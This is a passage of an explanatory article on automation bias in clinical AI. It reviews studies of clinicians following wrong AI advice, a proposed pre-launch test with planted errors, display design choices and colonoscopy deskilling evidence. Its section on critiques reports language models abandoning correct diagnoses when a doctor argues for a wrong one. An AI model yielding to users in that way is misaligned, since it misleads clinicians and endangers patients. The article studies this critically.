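According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in practice and still got most of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong. Nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how accurate the radiologists would have been alone. The figures therefore don't measure how much AI lowers accuracy, although people often quote them that way. The experiment also can't give a resistance rate, which requires an answer from each radiologist before they see the suggestion.

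Experience protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers looking for bulging arteries in the brain. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 7 out of 30 readings as unremarkable, compared with 19 without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 19 out of 30 as unremarkable both with and without it. Both studies had too few readers for a hospital to assume that its senior staff are safe from following wrong advice.

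A much larger experiment included the missing baseline. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants across 13 American states. The participants read accounts of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two cases without AI, then three with an ordinary AI model and three with a deliberately biased one. One biased model, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

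Without AI advice, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. By a rough calculation, the two effects would cancel out if about a fifth of all advice were like the biased model's (2.9 ÷ 14.2).

Half the participants also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with the biased model, even though its heatmaps sometimes highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density in an older patient. The difference from the group without heatmaps was small enough to be chance.

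### Whether planted errors and written cases exaggerate the risk

Much of this evidence comes from artificial tests. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than Sánchez would expect from systems in clinical use, and no patient could be harmed. The mix of patients is often unrealistic too. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of mammograms with and without cancer, whereas ordinary screening finds a few cancers per thousand women.

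Results from real care are more reassuring. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Readers with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. If they had been missing many cancers because the AI did not flag them, the AI group should have had more cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. The rate of these cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. This is good evidence that the system was safe overall, but readers may still have missed some cancers because of the AI while finding a larger number of others.

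*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, another randomised trial with real patients, looked for signs that doctors were adopting a chatbot's assessments. A classification program did barely better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The paper overstates this result by calling it compelling evidence against direct adoption. The comparison didn't single out the cases where the chatbot was wrong, and a few harmful reversals would hardly change the notes as a whole.

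The objection is right about how often harm occurs but weaker on how people respond to errors. A test with planted errors estimates how often clinicians follow wrong advice when it appears. To estimate harm, a hospital has to multiply that rate by how often the system is wrong when the clinician would have been right. CORA's own, unplanted errors spoiled 17 of 736 decisions, or about one in 43. This figure is more realistic, though it still comes from exam-style questions.

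Artificial tests may also understate the problem. When errors are rare, clinicians come to trust the system, and *MDEF-AI* lists a record of high accuracy among the conditions that strengthen automation bias. Time pressure could strengthen or weaken the bias, since the studies cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* disagree about its effect. A written case also leaves out the patient, whose appearance might have made the doctor doubt the advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* came closer to practice by giving physicians spoken suggestions during live simulated consultations, and it also reports a sign of overreliance.

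Results also vary widely between groups. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they said they trusted them less than the correct ones. It contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice of any kind. A hospital therefore can't use another group's results to determine how often its own staff will reject wrong advice, nor can it find out by asking them how much they trust the system.

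### A test for a hospital to run before launch

An emergency department might consider using a language model to read triage notes and list possible diagnoses. The department can measure the risk in three steps before the model influences any patient's care.

The department silently runs the model on the notes of several hundred past patients whose final diagnosis is known, and compares its lists of possible diagnoses with what the doctors thought at the time. This shows how often the doctors were wrong and the model right, and how often the reverse was true. It also collects the model's real mistakes, which are better test material than invented ones.

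In the test for errors of commission, 40 clinicians, from new residents to senior doctors, each work through 40 written cases over two or three sessions. They write a diagnosis, see the model's advice, and answer again. The advice is right in 27 cases and wrong in nine. In the other four, they reconsider without advice, which shows how many answers change anyway.

The nine errors should include persuasive explanations, citations that seem to fit, a systematic bias such as diagnosing pneumonia in everyone over 80, and several cannot-miss diagnoses ranked too low. Each clinician should get a different selection from a larger pool, so that the result doesn't depend on nine particular cases. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* used lists without the right diagnosis in 8 of 16 cases. Planting errors that often would give more data per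 clinician, but it would also teach clinicians, like students, to ignore the advice.

If the clinicians are right at first in 70% of cases, the nine errors produce about 252 decisions that test resistance (40 × 9 × 0.7), five times as many as in the CORA experiment. If resistance is 80%, the margin of error would be about five percentage points (1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 252)). The margin will be somewhat wider in practice because one doctor's answers tend to be similar. A small hospital could share the test with others that are considering the same product.

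**Errors of omission need a separate test.** The test above would miss most of these errors, because clinicians who have already written down their own diagnosis have done the searching they might have skipped if the model had flagged nothing. The clinicians should therefore read 20 further cases with the model on from the start and the same 20 with it off, six weeks apart. Half the clinicians should start with the model on, to avoid the order problem in the study by Taib and colleagues. In six of the cases, the model fails to mention a serious disease. That gives 240 readings with the model and 240 without, enough to measure a change in detection to within about eight percentage points.

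In both tests, the department should record:

- the first answer (where there is one), the final answer and the clinician's confidence in each
- whether the clinician opened the advice, and how long they spent on the case
- the clinician's experience
- how much harm the final answer would have done to the patient

The clinicians should know beforehand that some advice will be wrong, but not which, and should see the correct answers afterwards.

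The test contains far more errors than real care would, so the department has to combine the test's uptake and resistance rates with the frequencies from the silent run. For example, the doctors might have been wrong and the model right in 10% of past patients, and the doctors right and the model wrong in 5%. With an uptake of 64% and a resistance of 65%, doctors using the model would correct about 64 wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients and abandon about 18 right ones, a net gain of 4.6 percentage points.

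The department should agree in advance on what would stop the launch. No study has established the right thresholds, but these are reasonable ones to start from:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The estimated net effect in real patients is not clearly above zero | Do not launch |
| Among cannot-miss diagnoses, the model would spoil as many as it corrects | Do not launch, even if overall accuracy rises |
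| Clinicians detect the diseases that the model leaves out at least 10 points less often with it on | Do not launch until a changed version passes |
| Resistance is below 50% for any one type of error, such as a misleading citation | Delay, change how the advice appears and test again |
| One group, such as new residents, does worse with the model | Do not give that group access |

CORA would pass the first rule on its overall figures but fail the fourth because of its citations. During a delay, patients whom the model would have helped go without it, so the department should set a date for the new test.

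The result applies only to the version of the model that the clinicians used. When the maker replaces that version, the department should repeat at least a shorter test with new errors. Counting how often clinicians override the advice in daily work is easier, but Sánchez warns that a rate near zero could mean either that they have stopped checking or that the model is usually right.

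## Deciding what advice to show and when

If doctors follow too much wrong advice in the test before launch, the department may be able to fix the problem by changing what the screen shows and when, without a better model. It has to choose whether doctors write down their own view before seeing the advice, what form the advice takes, whether an explanation comes with it, and what the system does when its confidence is low.

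### Whether the doctor or the system goes first

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, a tendency psychologists call anchoring, so a doctor who sees the system's list of diagnoses first may never form a separate view. Writing a differential first gives the doctor something to compare with the list. But it takes time, and some doctors will then defend their answer instead of reconsidering it.

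*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) compared showing physicians the AI's analysis first with having them answer first. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven saw its analysis first. The other 43 wrote their own answers using conventional resources such as PubMed and Google, then pasted them into the system along with the case. Graders who didn't know the source of each answer scored the diagnoses, the evidence and the next steps.

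| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors with AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Doctors with AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between seeing the AI's analysis first and seeing it second was small enough to be chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the doctors who saw it first did significantly better. The second-opinion group scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis, so part of that group's gain may come from taking a second look. After they saw the analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

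The AI also anchored on the doctors' answers, despite instructions to analyse each case independently before considering them. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given them and 3% of the time when it was not. Doctors in the second-opinion group were therefore partly getting their own diagnoses back, which may be why answering first did not help them more.

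Newer models vary in how much a doctor's input changes their diagnoses. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) ran simulations with 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases. When the prompt included a doctor's list of diagnoses that omitted the right one, the models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it in their own lists. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Adding a sentence in which the doctor admitted being unsure recovered most or all of the loss in the three models tested with it.

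A simple remedy is for the doctor to commit to an answer first, and for the software to hide that answer from the model until the model has produced its own list. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing this. Its 97 participants, three quarters of them kidney specialists, worked on complex cases. The 53 in the AI group named three possible diagnoses, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could then revise their list. Their final lists included the right diagnosis 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

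When GPT-5 offered the right diagnosis, doctors corrected 85 of their 178 wrong answers (47.8%). They changed only one of 69 right answers to a wrong one. That figure may overstate their resistance to wrong advice, because the trial's totals suggest that the 69 include cases where GPT-5 agreed with the doctor.

The AI group's first answers were also right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the other group. The difference may be due to chance, but doctors who know that help is coming may put less work into a first answer. If so, requiring them to enter one before they see the AI's advice won't guarantee an independent view.

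Some evidence from outside medicine supports having doctors write down their own judgment before they see the AI's advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with 240 trainee teachers, found that those who judged first were less often misled, although they also had an extra review step. On balance, writing first is a sensible default when the doctor has a minute to spare, but a warning about something that could kill the patient within minutes should appear immediately.

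### One answer, a ranked list or a critique

A single diagnosis is quick to read but leaves out the alternatives. A ranked list fits the way doctors already work and may include a disease they forgot. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared these formats with a third, a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases with scans, either alone or with GPT-4's output in one of the three formats.

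| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often they followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% for the first item, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 points | 63–80% (first item) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors, while a list of five seemed complete and discouraged them from looking further.

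That may be right, but GPT-4 also gave better answers when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers kept only the cases where it was right in every format or wrong in every format, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the answer alone. Reasoning no longer had an advantage over the list, though this comparison leaves out many of the cases where the advice could have made a difference. The rates for following wrong advice are also uncertain, because GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven cases in each format.

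List order also matters in ordinary care. In the 102,059 virtual visits described earlier, clinicians chose the system's top-ranked diagnosis 60.9% of the time, according to *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*. A list sorted only by probability would put the torn aorta near the bottom, so cannot-miss diagnoses need to be listed separately.

A list can also vary in length. Conformal prediction uses past cases to make each list just long enough to include the right diagnosis at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. A long list indicates that the findings fit many diseases. But the chosen rate is an average, and the actual rate may be much lower for a rare disease. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that it is still unclear how such lists affect people's decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty.

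In a critique, the system comments on the doctor's own list of diagnoses, as QMR could in the 1980s. Everett and colleagues built a system that did this with a table showing who had proposed each diagnosis and the evidence for and against it. The doctor can go straight to the disagreements, which saves reading.

A critique is useful only if the model disagrees when it should. In the simulations by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-4o abandoned a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when the doctor argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with reasoning on did so at most 7.3% of the time, but it also accepted a correct argument only about 27% of the time. GPT-4o's agreement is therefore almost no evidence that the doctor is right, and arguing with GPT-5 is often pointless. Everett and colleagues found that their system omitted the comparison table in 10% of second-opinion cases. Ordinary software should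 build the table so that it always appears.

### When explanations help and when they mislead

Doctors often ask for explanations. One radiologist interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* would trust a system more if it could explain how it reached its answer, but more trust helps only when the answer is right.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Nature Medicine*) tested explanations on people with very different levels of knowledge. In one experiment, 623 lay people judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. They all saw an AI's prediction and its confidence, and some also saw a heatmap, similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

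| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanation made people follow the AI more, whether the AI was right or wrong. Because the AI was right on ten of every twelve images, the explanation still gave the largest average gain. By a rough calculation, the explanation would help more than the prediction alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 ÷ 11.3), but this counts a missed melanoma the same as a false alarm.

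The pattern was different for 153 primary care doctors, who had to name the skin disease in each photograph. The prediction alone raised their accuracy by 25.8 points and the written explanation by 17.7. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. However, the 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant, so it is a weak reason to remove explanations. The written explanations also made doctors' confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

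Wrong advice hardly misled the physicians in this study, and Xu and colleagues credit the physicians' expertise. But without AI, the physicians named the disease correctly only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct answers for wrong advice to change. A test on diseases they usually recognise would better show how well they resist wrong advice.

The same study found similar final accuracy whether people saw the AI's advice before or after making their own judgement. But seeing it first increased the share of doctors who were right only on cases the AI also got right, by 19 points among those with written explanations. That figure is very imprecise because there were only about 19 doctors in each combination of display and order.

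Explanations can improve specialists' average accuracy while making some of them less accurate. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were 79.9% accurate with AI advice alone and 82.7% accurate when it came with explanations. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

Dermatologists who used CORA often followed wrong advice when a cited passage seemed to support it. The screen should therefore show the exact sentence that supports a claim, and keep general facts about a disease separate from findings in the patient. For example, a guideline may correctly list chest pain as a symptom of a torn aorta, but that doesn't show that a particular patient with chest pain has one. Nobody has yet tested whether separating the two kinds of information helps clinicians resist wrong advice.

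### Confidence scores and staying silent

A confidence score helps only if it is well calibrated. In *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults*, a study of which medicines patients could stop taking, a language model's confidence scores never fell below 54%, even when it was wrong.

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often its answers agree. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) asked a small model a set of medical exam questions, eight times each. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, but they were wrong on 100 of those. A stronger model should make fewer such errors, but any model can repeat a mistake. Giving the model evidence against its answer was a better check, because the model changed wrong answers more often than right ones.

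Even a good uncertainty score may not change what the doctor does. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), a small survey of experts, found that an uncertainty score alone did not prevent overconfidence in the model. Explaining why the model was uncertain helped when it was wrong with high uncertainty, but had mixed effects when it was wrong with low uncertainty. An explanation such as "low confidence because nobody recorded the blood pressure" also tells a doctor what to check, which a score of "61%" does not.

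The system can also abstain, giving no advice when it is unsure. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) argues for this because doctors have to check every suggestion and a confident wrong one may mislead them. But abstaining leaves the hard cases to the doctor. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a system's accuracy on images of the digestive tract rose from 68.3% to 85.2% when it answered only the quarter of cases it was surest about, but it still caught only 61.1% of the abnormalities in those cases.

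*Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School has proposed showing advice only when the doctor is unsure. In his team's study of 227 radiologists, AI brought no improvement on average, but it helped when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI's confidence was high. The plan's weakness is that a doctor who is sure but wrong would never see the advice.

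Withholding a prediction can also mislead clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 hospital clinicians cases of respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. Clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw wrong predictions. Replacing those predictions with a message that the model was deferring to the clinician recovered part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw the message left more conditions untreated than they did without AI, even though they had confirmed beforehand that the message did not mean the patient was well.

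Perhaps doctors read a blank beside other predictions as a weak "no". The study also used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, which no real system can do. When a system abstains, it should at least show the doctor what to check, for example "Pneumonia not assessed: review the X-ray".

### Why the best display depends on the user

The radiologists gained most from step-by-step reasoning, while the primary care doctors seemed to gain least from written explanations. GPT-4 produced its reasoning before its diagnosis, so the reasoning could improve the diagnosis. The skin explanations justified a prediction that another model had already made. The radiologists were also working in their own field, reading scans, while the primary care doctors were naming diseases they seldom recognised.

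The best timing is also uncertain. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but had little effect afterwards. Early advice can help a doctor who would otherwise miss the disease, but it can also mislead one who would have found it. A hospital therefore can't tell from an average over both kinds of doctor which timing suits its own staff.

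Expertise affects how well people use AI advice. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, a study of early tooth decay, AI made people more confident in both their right and wrong answers. Dental radiologists were still clearly more confident when they were right, but the difference shrank for students and general dentists. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading risk estimates lowered the share of correct management decisions among 20 radiology residents from 84.0% to 67.3%. The share for more advanced residents barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%.

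The AI can show a specialist working in their own field its full reasoning, including the evidence against the diagnosis. A resident should first list their own likely diagnoses and then see the few findings that separate the leading ones, with a prompt to call a senior doctor if their list conflicts with the AI's. A persuasive paragraph is the riskiest format for lay people, who have little knowledge to check it against. They need to know what to do next and how urgent it is.

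Job titles are a poor guide to what advice someone needs. A senior dermatologist assessing chest pain on an emergency shift may need the same version of the advice as a resident.

### One patient, two layouts

Suppose the 58-year-old woman with chest pressure has a weaker pulse in her right arm, which a nurse has noted. A poor layout opens with the system's answer before the doctor has seen her:

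> **Most likely diagnosis: heart attack (92% confidence)**
>
> Three paragraphs explain why chest pressure at her age suggests a heart attack, with six references.
>
> Other possibilities: acid reflux, muscle strain, lung clot, aortic tear.
>
> **[Accept diagnosis]**

The doctor sees a confident answer first and the most dangerous alternative last. The explanation leaves out the weak pulse, and the references are about heart attacks in general. Accepting the answer is the easiest next step.

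A better layout starts with one line: "Weaker pulse in right arm. Measure blood pressure in both arms now." This prompts the urgent check without naming a disease. The doctor examines the woman and enters heart attack and reflux. Meanwhile, the model has made its own list without seeing the doctor's, and the software now compares them:

| Diagnosis | Listed by | Evidence for | Evidence against or missing | Next check |
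|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aortic tear (cannot miss)** | System only | Weaker pulse in right arm | Blood pressure in left arm not recorded | Urgent CT scan of the aorta |
| **Heart attack (cannot miss)** | Both | Chest pressure for an hour | First troponin normal, but too early to rule it out | Repeat troponin and electrocardiogram |
| **Lung clot (cannot miss)** | System only | Fast heart rate | Legs not examined | Examine legs, then decide on a scan |
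| Acid reflux | Doctor only | Pain began after a meal | Does not explain the weak pulse | Exclude the dangerous causes first |

The table has no percentages because the hospital hasn't checked the model's calibration on its own patients. Each piece of evidence links to the note it came from. If the doctor tries to order a blood thinner before entering a list, the table appears at once, because that treatment could be disastrous for a patient with a torn aorta. The software also saves the doctor's first list, so whoever signs off the diagnosis can see what changed.

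Some reasoning or evidence supports each part of this layout, but no trial has tested the whole. It also takes longer to use, and a hurried doctor may type "chest pain" in the box just to see the table. The department could randomly assign the clinicians in its pre-launch test to one layout or the other, with the same planted errors in both. The better layout should lead clinicians to reject more of the wrong advice without accepting less of the correct advice.

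## Keeping clinicians able to diagnose without the system

Even a good screen depends on a doctor who can tell when the advice is wrong, and years of working with the system might weaken that ability. This would be deskilling, as distinct from the never-skilling feared in students, who may not develop the ability at all. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, because hospitals already count what doctors find. There are only a few studies, and they seem to disagree.

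### How a skill fades

*Ontological deskilling*, a paper on expertise in precision medicine, summarises the usual explanation of how clinicians lose skills. When a machine takes over part of a task, clinicians get fewer chances to repeat it, correct their mistakes and consolidate what they know. An emergency doctor who once built every differential from memory may now be given the system's list, and after a few years may be slow to think of a torn aorta without it.

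Doctors who expect a polyp detector to draw a box around anything suspicious may also wait for the box instead of searching the whole bowel wall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, describes an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy videos when a detector was on.

The loss of feedback is easier to overlook. A doctor working alone may learn that they missed something from a colleague or when the patient returns. If the system catches it first, the patient is better off, but the doctor may never realise that they would have missed it.

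Forgetting a skill and becoming less watchful can happen at very different speeds. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who lost an automated system after using it for more than a decade and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Relearning such tasks takes time, but a doctor who has only become less watchful could recover much faster, perhaps as soon as someone points it out. Both problems would lower a doctor's unaided performance, and a single measurement isn't enough to distinguish them.

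### The Polish colonoscopy study

The usual measure of a doctor's performance in colonoscopy is the adenoma detection rate (ADR). An adenoma is a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and doctors can remove it during the examination.

**ADR** = colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma ÷ all colonoscopies

Patients of doctors with a higher adenoma detection rate (ADR) are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But a doctor who finds one adenoma and misses four gets the same credit as one who finds all five. The rate also depends heavily on who the patients are, since older people and men have more adenomas.

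*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced a polyp detector in late 2021 as part of a trial. The detector switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the detector arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the detector was introduced, to give doctors time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

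| | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma or cancer | ADR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the detector arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, detector off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, detector on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The rate in the 1,443 unaided examinations fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), where 1 means no change.

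The last row shows that the doctors' aided rate was about three points below the original 28.4%, though that difference could be chance. If AI had weakened only their unaided work, the detector should have raised the aided rate above 28.4%. Perhaps something else changed that winter and affected every examination. The doctors may also have become less careful whether the detector was on or off.

### Objections to the study

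The main objection is to the before-and-after design, because other things changed besides the use of AI. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, because Poland had suspended its bowel screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that busier and more tired doctors may have found less. Zhou notes that the study did not report withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out and would have shown whether doctors were rushing.

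The patients also differed between the two periods. In the second, 45% of those examined without AI were men, up from 38%, which should have raised the ADR, as Budzyń and colleagues point out. But their median age was 59 instead of 62, which should have lowered it. The analysis adjusted for sex and age, but it grouped ages only as under 60 and 60 or over. The centres also hadn't recorded why more than a third of the patients needed the examination. Sánchez adds that detection may vary with the season.

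Some of the fall may be a return to normal after an unusually good autumn. The rate fell by 12.1 points at the centre that started highest, at 39.7%, and much less at the two that started near 22%. Similarly, it fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for the centres.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a paper on how AI is changing the role of human judgement, also raises an objection to genuine skill loss that is weaker than it sounds. It points out that neither the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced ones, which are closer to becoming cancer, fell significantly. But the average number of adenomas dropped from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the ADR. Advanced adenomas held steady at about six per 100 examinations, but they are so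 rare that the study could not have ruled out a change of nearly half in either direction.

Three months is also a very short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years. Osmani suspects that the doctors changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues, who chose short periods so that little else would change, similarly suggest that doctors who rely on AI may become less motivated and less focused when it is off.

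The journal also printed several letters about the study, including *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say they meant the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question, and call for rigorous trials. Their description is fair because, although the unaided rate fell, the cause is uncertain, and reduced effort is a more likely explanation than lost ability.

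### A Norwegian trial that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without a detector, then with one, then without it again. Six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

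The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp they judged to be 5 mm or larger. Norway's national register uses this measure because it doesn't require waiting for a pathologist to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

| Share of colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
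| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The detector helped the less experienced doctors while it was on, but not the experienced ones. Once it was gone, neither group's results differed significantly from baseline, so the trial found neither deskilling nor a lasting gain.

The less experienced doctors' 36.3% mostly reflects who was doing the examinations rather than a lasting gain. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates performed only 56 colonoscopies between them in the last phase. An analysis that adjusted for differences between doctors found almost no change (odds ratio 1.03, 0.79 to 1.34).

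The result for this group is also hard to interpret because they were still learning. Their last-phase examinations were on average 17 months after their first-phase ones. They might have improved over that time, but a harmful effect of AI could have cancelled out the improvement. The trial can't rule this out because it had no group that never used the detector.

### Whether the two studies conflict

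The closest comparison is between the experienced doctors in each study.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 19 | 6 |
| When they worked unaided | On AI-free days, while using AI on other days | After the AI had gone |
| What counted as a success | At least one adenoma or cancer of any size | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, by the doctor's estimate |
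| Change in the unaided rate | 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% to 27.2% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The two studies' confidence intervals overlap, and both studies are consistent with a true odds ratio of 0.8, which would mean a fall from about 28% to 24%. The Norwegian interval runs from a loss of about five percentage points to a gain of about two. This is evidence against a loss as large as the Polish one, but it does not rule out a smaller loss that would still matter to patients.

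The trial's power, its chance of detecting a real change, supports the same conclusion. With roughly 1,060 examinations by the experienced group in each phase, the trial had about a 90% chance of detecting a six-point fall in that group, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a three-point fall. The true chances are lower because these rough estimates ignore the similarity between examinations by the same doctor.

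Pedersen and colleagues planned the trial to detect a rise from 30% to 35% and estimated that they needed 688 examinations per phase in each group. The standard formula for 80% power gives about twice that number: (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,372. The less experienced group had only 476 examinations in the last phase, well short of 1,372.

The studies also measured different things. Budzyń and colleagues measured how doctors work on a day without AI when they expect to have it back soon. Pedersen and colleagues measured how they work after it has been permanently removed, and suggest that any loss may disappear after the removal. If so, both results could be right. However, the last phase lasted months, so its average could hide a dip in the first few weeks, when an unexpected outage would do harm.

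The choice of measure could also matter, because detectors mainly help with small growths. If the Polish doctors had become worse only at finding those, a count of larger polyps would not show it. The Norwegian doctors may also have taken too little notice of the detector to become dependent on it. The experienced ones gained nothing from it, and some doctors in the trial found its sound annoying.

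The two studies are compatible. Together they suggest that, during a period when they use an AI detector, experienced doctors may find less on the days they work without it. The studies give no sign of a large, permanent loss, but neither followed doctors through years of continuous use.

### A three-year study of learning curves

In a longer study at a single centre in Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) put detectors in half of the examination rooms and tracked the centre's endoscopists from 2021 to 2023. They analysed 4,712 patients, half examined with AI and half without, matched to make the groups similar. They then plotted each group of doctors' results as a running total, which climbs faster when doctors find adenomas more often than expected.

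Detection without AI did not decline over the three years. Doctors who had started with an ADR of at least 25% improved even in the rooms without AI, and the others showed no significant change. This is reassuring because these doctors, like the Polish ones, kept switching between working with and without AI. But doctors can improve over three years for many reasons, and the study had no comparison group that never used AI.

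*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls it the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. That claim is too strong for a study at one centre, especially since the team included the system's developers, as the editorial notes. The editorial also says that the fall in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, but everyone in that study was highly experienced.

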